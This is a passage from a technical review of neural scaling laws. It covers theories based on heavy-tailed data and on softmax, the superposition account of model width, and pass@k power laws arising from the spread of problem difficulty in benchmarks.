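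Later work on practical methods has been less encouraging. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score individual examples generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, and so cannot beat the power law. This is consistent with the limits Sorscher and colleagues derived for inaccurate scores. They also found that most existing scoring methods worked poorly on ImageNet, where even the best could discard only about 20% of the images without increasing the error. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) derives exact scaling laws for rules that keep the easiest or hardest examples, and finds that the best rule depends on the setting. These results do not establish whether pruning can change the exponent of a large language model. Under the Zipf account, improving the pruning rule for text should raise the exponent in the number of tokens kept from α/(1+α)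 towards α, but no further.

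## Theory and experiments without a power law in the data

Ordinary text always has a heavy tail, so we cannot use it to test whether scaling laws depend on one. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on random walks without a heavy tail, and the loss still followed a power law. Other theorists derive power laws from the softmax function or from the crowding of features inside a network, and the exponents they derive should be the same for almost any data.

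### Random walks on a random graph

In an Erdős-Rényi graph, every pair of nodes has the same probability of being joined by an edge. The main graph in these experiments had 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 edges, so a typical node had about 13 neighbours. A random walk moves at each step to a randomly chosen neighbour, and the sequence of nodes it visits serves as text, with one token per node. Neither the node frequencies nor the transition probabilities follow a power law, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially.

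Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers of many sizes to predict the next node, using a single pass over datasets of many sizes. The reducible loss fell with an average exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. The squared error of the power-law fits was about 24 times smaller than that of the best exponential fits for data, but only about seven times smaller for model size.

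The simplest Zipf account predicts that error falls exponentially here, as it does for Hutter's memorising learner when all items are equally common. Each edge allows two steps, one in each direction, and all 106,584 steps are equally common. After a million tokens, a learner that needed to see each step only once would have less than a 0.01% chance of having missed a given step.

### How much is ordinary estimation error?

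The transformer has to learn probabilities as well as which steps are possible, and estimating probabilities from a sample produces a power law of its own. Suppose a learner simply counts how often each neighbour follows each node. For a node with k neighbours it must estimate k − 1 free probabilities, and with n observations of the node this adds about (k − 1)/(2n) to the loss there. If the node has frequency p, then n is pD. The node also has weight p in the average loss, so p cancels and the node contributes (k − 1)/(2D). For a graph with M edges and V nodes, the total is

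L − E ≈ (2M − V) / (2D)

For the main graph this is about 49,000/D, or 0.005 at ten million tokens. The exponent is 1 for any set of frequencies if the learner has seen every node many times. Bialek and colleagues' ideal learner has the same excess loss, with 2M − V as the number of unknown parameters, so a power law in these data is unsurprising.

The exponent of 0.75 is harder to explain. With each tenfold increase in data, the ratio of the transformer's reducible loss to the counting error grows by a factor of about 1.8, so estimation error makes up a shrinking share of the loss. Much of the rest may come from incomplete optimisation, because in single-pass training the amount of data also fixes the number of training steps. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that letting the number of steps vary more independently of the amount of data could raise the data exponent.

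The counting argument does not cover model size. Barkeshli and colleagues speculate that a larger network has more low-loss solutions that gradient descent can reach. If so, the power law in model size might disappear with perfect optimisation at each size, since small models can often represent a good solution that training fails to find. They also leave open whether power laws develop in the network's internal activations, which would bring the result closer to the spectral theories.

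### From random graphs to natural language

Barkeshli and colleagues repeated the experiment on other graphs and on simplified versions of English web text. The simplest version comes from a bigram model, which picks each token using only the previous one. Generating this text is a random walk on a graph of about 50,000 tokens and 33 million weighted edges. For intermediate versions, they trained transformers with one or two layers on the web text and sampled new text from these models.

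| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős-Rényi graph, 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Erdős-Rényi graph, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Erdős-Rényi graph, 50,000 nodes | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Graph with power-law connectivity, 8,192 nodes | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Bigram model of English | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
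| Natural English | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The random-graph exponents vary widely with the size of the graph. On the largest graph, the power law fitted only about three times better than an exponential for model size and eight times better for data. The steep exponents on that graph may describe a transitional part of the curve rather than a stable power law. Barkeshli and colleagues also report that the random-graph results depended on careful tuning and that most of their fitted exponents changed with the range of the fit.

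In the simplified languages, the exponent for model size drops by almost half from the bigram model's text to the one-layer transformer's, then barely changes. The exponent for data declines more gently. The bigram model's text, whose token frequencies have a heavy tail, gave the cleanest power laws. For data scaling, the power-law fit had a squared error nearly 400 times smaller than the exponential fit. A power law in the data is therefore not necessary for a power law in the loss, but it may make the power law in the loss clearer.

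### The one-third law

The last layer of a language model gives each token in the vocabulary a score y_i, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities exp(y_i) / Σ exp(y_j). To put nearly all the probability on one token, the model must raise that token's score far above the others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that this can be slow enough to make the loss fall as a power law in training time, with exponent 1/3.

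Let the sharpness β be the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose the model already ranks the tokens correctly, so that training only has to increase β. The argument is easiest to follow with two leading candidates:

1. On a given example, the correct token's score is ahead of the runner-up's by βΔ, where the gap Δ depends on the example. The loss is ln(1 + exp(-βΔ)), which is close to exp(-βΔ) when βΔ is large.
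2. Some examples are nearly ties, as "dog" and "cat" might be after "my favourite pet is a". If the density of gaps near zero is ρ, the average loss is ρ ∫ ln(1 + exp(-βΔ)) dΔ, which equals π²ρ/(12β).
3. The slope of this loss is proportional to 1/β², so under gradient descent dβ/dt = c/β² for some constant c.
4. Solving this equation gives β³ ≈ 3ct. The sharpness therefore grows as t^(1/3), and the loss falls as t^(-1/3).

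The average in step 2 is a mixture of exponentials that decay with sharpness instead of time, each at a rate equal to its gap. The near-ties are the components that decay slowly. Since the share of examples with gaps up to r is ρr, Karamata's theorem gives a loss proportional to 1/β. This result does not depend on rare skills, but it does require near-ties in the data.

The exponent changes if near-ties are unusually rare. If the share of gaps up to r is proportional to r^q, the same steps make the loss fall as t^(-q/(q+2)). The exponent is 1/3 for q = 1 and 1/2 for q = 2. If every gap exceeds some minimum, β grows only logarithmically and the loss falls roughly as 1/t. The random walks may be closer to this case, because a neighbour of the current node never nearly ties with a node the walk can't move to next. That could be why the data exponents for random walks are well above 1/3.

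The one-third law also requires β to be large but still far below the target sharpness β*. For n tokens with independent Gaussian scores, β must exceed about √(2 ln n). When β gets close to β*, the loss becomes approximately quadratic and the remaining error decays exponentially. If the target distribution is flat, the whole curve is close to exponential. Training time grows as β³, so a target ten times as sharp makes the power law last a thousand times as long.

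### Toy networks and the Pythia models

Liu and colleagues tested the law on a one-layer network with 128 outputs that learned to imitate a fixed network of the same form. They varied β* from about 0.6 to 600. For flat targets, the loss fell almost exponentially. For sharp targets, the loss approached a straight line on log-log axes, with the same slope whatever the value of β*. In a numerical check with β* = 100, the loss fell as β^(-1.15) and its gradient as β^(-2.26), instead of the predicted powers of 1 and 2. The measured powers imply a time exponent of 0.35. A small network trained on handwritten digits also had an exponent of 0.35.

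The derivation assumes that the weights change only in size, not in direction. When Liu and colleagues added weight decay, which limits growth in the weights, the sharpness stopped increasing but the loss kept falling with an exponent of about 1/3. They attribute this to rotation of the weights but have no derivation for it.

*A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) gives a more complete theory. Its one-layer classifier can rotate as well as grow, and it learns from small, noisy batches. Late in training, only examples close to the boundary between two classes still affect the classifier, and the width of this region shrinks as t^(-1/3). The loss therefore falls with exponent 1/3, with or without noise. The share of wrong answers also falls with exponent 1/3, but only because batch noise keeps disturbing the boundary.

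If the learning rate shrinks as t^(-γ), with γ between 0 and 1, the exponent for wrong answers rises to (2 + γ)/6 and the exponent for the loss falls to (1 − γ)/3. For γ = 1/2, these are about 0.42 and 0.17.

Liu and colleagues tested language models using Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They measured time as the sum of the learning rates up to each checkpoint and fitted a power law plus a constant to each model's curve, for models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The exponents were all close to 1/3. After they subtracted each model's constant, the curves for different sizes nearly coincided, and did so more closely against this measure of time than against the number of steps. The OLMo 2 models gave similar results.

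Whether the output layer causes this pattern is less clear. Liu and colleagues estimate that natural text is as peaked as a distribution from Gaussian scores with β* = 6.9, while the lower limit for a vocabulary of 32,000 is 4.6. The cube of the ratio is 3.4, so the power law should last for little more than a threefold increase in training time, but the Pythia fits cover more than a hundredfold increase. A single β* may understate the true range, since some tokens are far more predictable than others. However, the output scores in Pythia stopped getting sharper long before the loss stopped falling.

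### The extension to attention

Transformers also use softmax in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the current prediction. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (September 2026), Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore built a toy network with two softmaxes. The inner one mixes eight alternative transformations of the input, and the outer one produces the prediction. The loss fell with exponent 1/3 if either softmax had to become sharp, and much faster if neither did.

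The inner softmax can slow the whole network because the 1/β law doesn't depend on cross-entropy. In a near-tie with gap Δ, an error in the inner probabilities remains until β is larger than about 1/Δ. The share of examples with gaps smaller than about 1/β is proportional to 1/β, so any smooth measure of the error that is zero only for a perfect match also falls as 1/β. The paper proves this under mild conditions, and gradient descent then gives the one-third law as before.

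In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, many attention heads in later layers were sharply peaked, some much more so than the output distribution. Both the attention heads and the output distribution had near-ties. Late in training, the scores in some attention heads kept growing roughly as t^(1/3), while the output scores did not.

To remove the output softmax from training, the researchers then trained a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to match the raw scores of an already trained copy, using squared error. Learning did not become much faster, which it should have if the output softmax were the only bottleneck. The output layer's sharpness levelled off, but some attention heads continued to sharpen, and the late part of the loss curve fitted a power law with exponent 1/3 plus a constant. This result is the best evidence that softmax inside a language model can limit training,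 although it comes from one small model and a fit with an adjustable constant.

### Superposition and the width of a model

The one-third law concerns training time. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) addresses model size, starting from the fact that a language model must represent far more features than it has dimensions. Its width m, the number of dimensions in its internal vectors, is at most a few thousand, while its vocabulary alone contains tens of thousands of tokens. In superposition, the model gives each feature its own direction, so the directions overlap.

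Their toy network compresses a list of n features into m dimensions and then reconstructs it. Feature i is active with frequency p_i. Without superposition, the network represents the m most common features perfectly and ignores the others, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If p_i is proportional to i^(-(1+α)), this total scales as m^(-α), as in the quantization model. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

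With strong superposition, every feature has a direction, and the loss comes from interference. An active feature j also produces a false signal for feature i, equal to the overlap between their directions. In a network of width m, the squares of a unit vector's overlaps with m perpendicular directions add up to 1, so a randomly chosen direction has an average squared overlap of 1/m. Arranging the directions carefully hardly helps when there are many more features than dimensions, because a geometric bound then puts the largest squared overlap at about 1/m or more. The squared error is therefore proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width halves it.

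Frequencies matter again if they are very unequal. Only about m²/2 directions can keep their overlaps this small, and the rarer features beyond that number interfere more. The total frequency of those features is proportional to (m²)^(-α), or m^(-2α). In the simulations, the width exponent was close to the larger of 1 and 2α, so the rarer features affected it only when α was above 1/2. This rule is empirical. A sum of two fixed power laws would normally decay with the smaller exponent, so training must shift error between common and rare features.

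Weight decay controlled the amount of superposition in the simulations. Exponential, linear and power-law frequencies all gave exponents near 1 when superposition was strong, but only power-law frequencies gave a power-law loss when it was weak.

In four families of language models with up to about 70 billion parameters, squared overlaps between the output vectors of different tokens fell roughly as 1/m, and the fitted width exponent for the loss was 0.91 ± 0.04. But the wider models are usually deeper too, so part of the improvement may come from depth. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the match supports an interpretation of the output layer but does not identify what drives the loss elsewhere in the network.

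Superposition does not explain the largest random-graph exponent. In a two-layer transformer, the number of parameters grows between linearly and quadratically with the width m, so a loss proportional to 1/m would give an exponent between 1/2 and 1 for model size. This is far below the 2.44 on the graph with 50,000 nodes.

### The universality hypothesis

In June 2026, Liu and Gore combined these results in *Neural Scaling Universality*, the position paper that proposes fixed exponents and variable coefficients. Their formula for the loss is

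L = E + c_τ τ^(-1/3) + c_m / m + c_ℓ / ℓ

where τ is the training time adjusted for the learning rate and ℓ is the number of layers. The depth term assumes that layers make similar small corrections, whose errors average out as the number of layers grows.

The familiar scaling laws follow from this formula. A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters, and the best ratio of width to depth is the same at every model size. N therefore grows as m³, and the width and depth terms both fall as N^(-1/3). If τ is proportional to the number of tokens D, the data penalty falls as D^(-1/3). The best split of a computing budget C then increases N and D in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, and the reducible loss falls as C^(-1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much computation.

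Liu and Gore refitted three sets of models. They fixed the exponents at their theoretical values for the main fits, then let them vary as a check. Farseer is a set of models from a separate scaling study.

| Models | Exponent for | Predicted | Fitted freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | Data | 0.33 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
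| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | Data | 0.33 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Farseer | Model size | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The fitted values are close to the predictions, though the Chinchilla width exponent and the Farseer size exponent are two to three standard errors below them. Liu and Gore excluded 10 of 245 Chinchilla points and 80 of 404 Farseer points as undertrained. They chose the cut-offs that gave the smallest uncertainties in the fitted constants.

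The coefficients varied more, and they imply that the best number of training tokens per parameter is about 21 for Farseer, 36 for Chinchilla and, with large uncertainty, 60 for Pythia. On this view, developers can improve the coefficients by changing the data, architecture or optimiser, but a better exponent would require a different kind of model.

Barkeshli and colleagues' results fit this hypothesis less well. When they fitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size, the exponent for dataset size ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. In their own two-layer transformers trained on natural text, the exponent for model size was 0.35 with standard settings and 0.50 with a method that adjusts initial weights and learning rates to the model's width. Batch size and context length also differed between those runs, so the comparison does not isolate the method's effect.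 But it suggests that training details can affect a measured exponent, at least in small models.

### The data-based reply

An observed exponent of 1/3 does not favour the softmax explanation over one based on the data, because skills with α = 1/2 and Cagnetta and colleagues' artificial grammar also give 1/3. A match would be stronger evidence if the theorist had measured the tail in advance. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* attempts this and, according to Liu and Gore, predicts data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19. Liu and Gore accept that these values agree with the early part of training but argue that softmax determines the exponent once the model's predictions become peaked.

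A heavy enough tail can also hide the one-third law. Kühn and colleagues worked out a model with many separate subtasks whose frequencies are proportional to i^(-(1+α)). The error on every subtask falls as the cube root of the number of examples seen for that subtask, but rare subtasks start late. The total error then falls with exponent

b = min(1/3, α/(1+α))

The tail is the slower process and determines the exponent if α is below 1/2, while softmax determines it if α is above 1/2. The one-third law is therefore an upper limit on the speed of learning, and the exponent would be universal only if the tail of skills in text were light enough. If skills were distributed like words (α = 0), the tail would limit the speed of learning.

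However, if a network has room only for the common subtasks, its loss approaches the lowest value that network can reach with exponent 1/3, even when the tail is heavy. Kühn and colleagues suggest that this may be true of the Pythia models, because each trained for a long time at a fixed size. If so, the Pythia curves would show how a model refines skills it already has, and larger models trained on more data could still do better because they learn rarer skills.

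### Experiments that could separate the accounts

The most direct test is to change the tail of the data while keeping the network and its softmaxes the same. The table gives the predicted data exponents for single-pass training with a model large enough for all the skills.

| Tail of the skill frequencies | Tail alone | Softmax alone | Slower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
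| α = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| α = 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| α = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An experiment would need values of α on both sides of 1/2, and the data must contain near-ties, which the parity tasks lack.

In *Universal One-third Time Scaling*, Liu and colleagues ran a version of this test on their one-layer network. They gave a power-law spectrum to the inputs in some runs and to the target network in others. In both cases the exponent stayed at 1/3 as they varied the spectrum's steepness. When they removed the softmax and trained on squared error, the spectrum did control the result. Inputs with equal variance in every direction led to exponential decay, while eigenvalues falling as i^(-2) gave an exponent close to the 1/2 that spectral theory predicts.

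This shows that softmax can override a power law in the data, but the test was an easy one. With eigenvalues falling as i^(-2), the spectral exponent is 1/2, which means faster decay than softmax's 1/3, so softmax would be the slower process anyway. The inputs also had only 32 dimensions, and so few eigenvalues cannot sustain a slow tail for long.

The reverse test keeps the data fixed and changes the network. The experiment with the 160-million-parameter Pythia model shows that removing the output softmax is not enough, so a decisive test would also have to replace softmax in attention. The exponent should then rise above 1/3 if softmax is the bottleneck, but stay the same if the data are. Another test would keep the network fixed and remove near-ties from the training data, which should speed up learning only if the softmax account is right.

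Existing loss curves for single tokens provide evidence. If training only increases β, the loss on an example with gap Δ is ln(1 + exp(-βΔ)), with β growing as t^(1/3). On a logarithmic time axis, this curve also has a plateau followed by a fall, but the fall is very gradual. Reaching 10% of the initial loss takes about 6,000 times as much training as reaching 90%. Wang and colleagues saw token losses drop steeply within a short stretch of training. The growth of β cannot by itself explain those drops, but a model that acquires skills at different times can.

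## Repeated attempts at problems of unequal difficulty

Researchers can learn little from a loss curve about the exponentials that make it up, so in theories of training they have to assume the mixture or infer it indirectly. When a model attempts each problem in a benchmark many times, researchers can measure the exponentials one by one. Each problem contributes one exponential, whose decay rate follows from the model's success rate on that problem.

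### Failure on one problem and on a whole benchmark

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. It suits tasks in which a program can check the answers, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. For a problem with success probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, equals exp(-rk) with r = −ln(1 − p). For hard problems r is almost the same as p. The average failure rate over a benchmark is

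F(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

where f is the difficulty distribution, the density of success rates across the problems. F(k) is 1 minus the benchmark's average pass@k.

Suppose that p is 0.1 for every problem in one benchmark. After 100 attempts at each problem, a fraction 0.9^100, or about 0.003%, remain unsolved. In another benchmark, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The integral is then exactly 1/(k+1), so about 1% remain unsolved. The second benchmark has an average success rate of 50% on a single attempt, compared with 10% for the first, and its failure rate stays lower until the 34th attempt. From then on its failure rate is higher because its hardest problems are rarely solved. Those still unsolved after 100 attempts have an average success rate of only about 1% per attempt.

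| Success rates across problems | Unsolved after 1 attempt | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 0.1 | 90% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| Even between 0.01 and 1 | 49.5% | 0.36% | 0.000004% |
| Even between 0 and 1 | 50% | 0.99% | 0.10% |
| Density proportional to p | 33% | 0.019% | 0.0002% |
| Density proportional to p^(-2/3) | 75% | 19% | 8.9% |

The second and third rows differ only in whether they include the hardest 1% of problems. Including them barely changes the failure rate on the first attempt, but between 100 and 1,000 attempts the failure rate falls tenfold with those problems and about 84,000-fold without them.

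### Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from an earlier study in which seven Pythia models each made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k, but the average over all 128 problems followed a power law.

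The curves for single problems are weak evidence that failure rates fall exponentially, because the standard way of estimating them makes them nearly exponential. For a problem with c successes in n attempts, the estimated failure rate at k is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no success. With one success in ten attempts, half of all sets of five contain no success. (Substituting p = 0.1 into (1 − p)^k gives 59%, but that estimate is biased.) The standard estimate depends only on c and n, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) proves that its value at one k determines its value at every other k. The average curve across problems is more informative, because its shape depends on how the success rates vary.

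Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the formula −ln(pass@k) = a k^(-b). The left side is close to the failure rate only when that rate is small, and the smaller models' failure rates were never small. The last two columns of the table were calculated from the fitted formula.

| Pythia model | Fitted b | Unsolved after 10,000 attempts | Local exponent of the failure rate there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.194 | 74% | 0.09 |
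| 410 million | 0.286 | 33% | 0.23 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.336 | 17% | 0.31 |
| 12 billion | 0.370 | 13% | 0.35 |

For the largest model, b describes fairly well how the failure rate falls. The smallest model still fails on about 95 of the 128 problems after 10,000 attempts, so its b is a poor measure of the late decay that the theory describes.

Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the difficulty distributions from the same attempts, using a flexible curve whose density behaves as p^(b-1) near zero. The curve also needed an adjustable maximum success rate, because even the easiest problems often had success rates of only 1% to 10%. The fitted values of b agreed closely with those from the pass@k curves. This is good evidence that the spread of difficulty produces the power law, though it only checks consistency within one dataset and does not test a prediction about new data.

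### The two theorems

The first theorem says that if f(p) is close to C p^(b-1) near zero, with C and b positive, then

F(k) ~ C Γ(b) k^(-b)

For hard problems, where p is small, (1 − p)^k is very close to exp(−kp), so the earlier rule for a density of decay rates applies, with p as the decay rate and k in place of training time.

The second theorem is the converse. If F(k) ~ A k^(-b), no problem has p exactly zero, and f is regular near zero, then f(p) ~ (A/Γ(b)) p^(b-1) near zero. Together, the theorems show that a power-law density near zero is sufficient for F(k) to follow a power law and, under these conditions, necessary.

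The converse is the Tauberian direction. Here Karamata's theorem needs a regularity condition only for the last step, from the running total to the density. Schaeffer and colleagues require the density to be continuous down to zero and free of pathological oscillations. Taken literally, continuity at zero excludes every Pythia model, because each has b below 1 and so a density that grows without limit near zero. Requiring the density to be monotone near zero instead, as in the earlier derivation, avoids this problem.

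As with any mixture of exponentials, the failure rate falls faster than a power law if the hard tail (problems with p near zero) is missing or thins out too quickly. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves this for densities that vanish at least as fast as exp(-c/p^q) near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found power laws for most models in a second dataset, on attempts to elicit harmful answers, but the failure rate fell faster for one model that lacked a hard tail.

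It is unclear why the distribution of problem difficulty in benchmarks should have the kind of tail that produces a power law. One conjecture is that designers deliberately choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty. Another is selection, since researchers are more likely to take an interest in a clean power law than in an irregular curve.

### Forecasting from the difficulty distribution

A developer may want to know pass@k for a k much larger than the number of attempts they can run. The usual method fits a straight line to the measured part of the curve on log-log axes. This can fail even with perfect data. If F(k) = 0.9/k + 0.1 k^(-0.2), the curve falls with an exponent of about 0.8 between one and ten attempts, but only 0.21 between 1,000 and 10,000, because the second term starts smaller but shrinks more slowly, and by then it makes up most of F(k).

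Schaeffer and colleagues proposed estimating b from the difficulty distribution instead. Their estimator counts the successes on each problem, sorts the problems into bins by success rate and finds the curve that best matches the bins. With n attempts per problem, nobody can measure a success rate between zero and 1/n, but the number of problems in that range is known, and the curve must match that number too. The exponent of the curve near zero gives b.

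Schaeffer and colleagues report that their method has a relative error about ten times smaller than the straight-line method's, or equivalently that it needs two to four orders of magnitude less sampling. They measured this on synthetic data with a known exponent. On the real data, they showed only that the two methods agree when both use every available attempt.

Kazdan's group, which overlaps with Schaeffer's, later found that the estimator's binning puts too much weight on the hard tail, so its forecasts of pass@k are too low at large k. Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that the success rates follow a beta distribution, whose density also behaves as a power of p near zero, and fit its two parameters to the observed success counts by maximum likelihood. They also allocate more attempts to hard problems. If the success rates were known in advance, the best allocation would favour problems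 with p near 1/(2k). For a forecast at k = 1,000, the model solves such problems about once in 2,000 attempts.

The new method predicted pass@k better than both older ones in almost every setting on mathematics, coding and safety benchmarks with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. The straight-line method sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues caution that a company with hundreds of millions of users may need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts than they tested.

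### What a fixed number of attempts can reveal

Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that every such forecast depends on the assumed shape of the difficulty distribution. With n attempts per problem, the distribution of success counts determines only the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n. Different difficulty distributions can share all of these averages and still differ near p = 0.

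With three attempts per problem, zero, one, two and three successes are equally likely if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The same is true of a benchmark in which half the problems have p = 0.211 and the other half have p = 0.789. After 100 attempts, the failure rate is 1% on the first benchmark and about 1 in 40 billion on the second. Adding problems does not help distinguish the benchmarks, because the success counts from three attempts have the same distribution in both. Singh and Singh construct a similar pair for 64 attempts, in which one failure rate eventually falls as 1/k and the other exponentially.

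They then used public data with 10,000 attempts per problem to measure how much this matters in practice. For Llama 3 8B on 128 MATH problems, the measured failure rate after 1,000 attempts was 6.7%. An evaluator who knew the exact distribution of counts from 16 attempts could conclude only that this rate lies between 0.09% and 17%. With 64 attempts, the range narrows to between 6.6% and 6.8%. These ranges exclude the sampling error of a small benchmark, which would widen them.

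The beta distribution did reasonably well in three of the four cases that Singh and Singh examined, where its forecasts of the failure rate were 6% to 43% too high. The fourth case was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 3 70B had a success rate of 0.13% on one of the 127 problems and above 20% on all the others. Because no smooth two-parameter curve can describe a single isolated hard problem, the beta distribution forecast that only 0.001% of attempts at k = 1,000 would fail, when the best estimate was about 0.2%.

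*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) suggests recovering the difficulty distribution from the pass@k curve by an inverse transform. This is as sensitive to small errors as recovering decay rates from a loss curve.

### Unsolvable problems, small benchmarks and dependent attempts

Some problems may have a success rate of exactly zero. The failure rate then levels off at their share of the benchmark, which acts like an irreducible loss. Both theorems exclude this case. Repeated failures cannot prove that a problem's success rate is exactly zero. For example, Llama 3 70B failed to solve 87 of 140 programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each. If all 87 are impossible for the model, its failure rate will never fall below 62%. But a problem with a success rate of one in 100,000 would also have about a 90% chance of going unsolved in 10,000 attempts, and the model would very probably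 solve it within a million.

A finite benchmark also has a hardest problem, and once only that problem remains, failure falls exponentially. How soon this happens depends on b. With 128 problems and success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 (b = 1), the hardest typically has p around 1/128, so the power law ends after roughly a hundred attempts. With b = 1/3, the hardest has p around 1/128³, and the power law could last for about two million attempts. But after 10,000 attempts only about five problems would remain unsolved, so one unusual problem could change the measured exponent considerably.

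The formula (1 − p)^k also assumes that each attempt starts fresh and has the same p. It does not apply when a model reads its earlier errors and revises its answer, because p then changes from one attempt to the next. Singh and Singh point out that p depends on the prompt, the length limit and the program that checks answers as well as on the problem, so changing any of these can change the tail.

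### Newer models

*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) tested the power law on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each model attempted every problem once, then attempted the unsolved ones again, and so on, so the remaining problems were harder in every round. If the success rates have a beta distribution with exponent b, the number of unsolved problems divided by the number solved in the next round grows by 1/b per round, so the slope of a straight-line fit gives b.

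For Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, this method and the pass@k curve up to 100 attempts both gave an exponent of 0.34. The two estimates used the same recorded attempts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate experiments would be. Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved almost every problem within a few rounds, which left too few hard problems to estimate an exponent. These results do not show whether the failure rates of current models follow a power law, and testing that would require harder problems.

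The average number of attempts needed to solve a problem is the sum of F(k) over all k from zero, which is infinite if F falls as k^(-b) with b at most 1. If a developer works on each problem until the model solves it, a few very hard problems therefore take up most of the attempts. With this approach and b = 0.34, ten times as many attempts solve only about 2.2 times as many problems. Moving to the next problem after every failure avoids this. In an experiment on GSM8K, Meir and colleagues found that the smaller Llama model solved 81% of the problems in one round, compared with 34% when it used the same number of attempts to finish each problem before starting the next.

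Further training can affect the tail of hard problems differently from the average. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. The model then becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve but less likely to solve the hardest ones, even in 256 attempts. In the linear model of *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, by contrast, the final slope depends only on the distribution of difficulty, not on the amount of training data, once the model's systematic error is small enough.

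### Why the power laws of training need a separate explanation

The model does not change during repeated attempts, so the probability that it fails every attempt at a given problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, because independent probabilities multiply. Training changes the model, and no similar rule determines how the loss on a single token falls, which often stays flat and then drops. Every benchmark problem also counts equally, whereas a skill's share of the training loss depends on how often text requires it. Benchmark designers choose their problems, so a heavy tail of difficulty in MATH is not evidence of a heavy tail of skills in ordinary text.

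Results from the Pythia models show that the two exponents are different quantities. The exponent for repeated attempts nearly doubles between the smallest and the largest model, from 0.19 to 0.37. The exponent for training time, which Liu and colleagues measured on Pythia models, stays close to 1/3 at every size.

For training, Schaeffer and colleagues only hypothesize that the loss is a sum of many functions of computing power and that a single power law dominates once computing power is large enough. They do not identify these functions or measure their weights. Their formula also includes terms that decay more slowly than any power law, and these would eventually outweigh the power law unless they were practically constant.

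## Measurements on trained models and on text

Nobody has a list of the components of a training loss like the list of problems in a benchmark. Researchers have looked for these components in a language model's gradients and in the statistics of text, and have checked whether published scaling exponents are related as the skill model requires.

### Clustering tokens by gradient

Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on about ten million tokens for seven Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding token embeddings. The average loss of the six smaller models fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit this trend. Token losses close to zero were by far the most common and became more common as the models grew, but they contributed little to the average. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10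 bits, to which the model had given a probability between 1/32 and 1/1,024.

To find candidate skills, Michaud and colleagues compared gradients. The gradient for a token lists how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on that token. If a model uses the same internal mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. The method works as follows:

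1. Choose 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicts with a probability above 90%, leaving out those it could copy from earlier in the text.
2. Calculate the gradient for each token and the angle between every pair of gradients.
3. Sort the tokens into a chosen number of clusters, such as 400, so that gradients within a cluster are similar.

Many of the clusters made sense. In one, the model continued a numerical sequence each time, though the numbers differed. Most clusters contained a single repeated token, which the model usually predicted for the same reason. In a second model, trained on children's stories, one cluster consisted of commas after phrases such as "One day".

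If each cluster is a skill, its size shows how often text requires that skill. Cluster size should then fall with rank i as i^(-(1+α)), where α is the exponent for model size. An α of 0.083 implies a slope of −1.083 on log-log axes. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, and estimated the uncertainty as at least 0.2.

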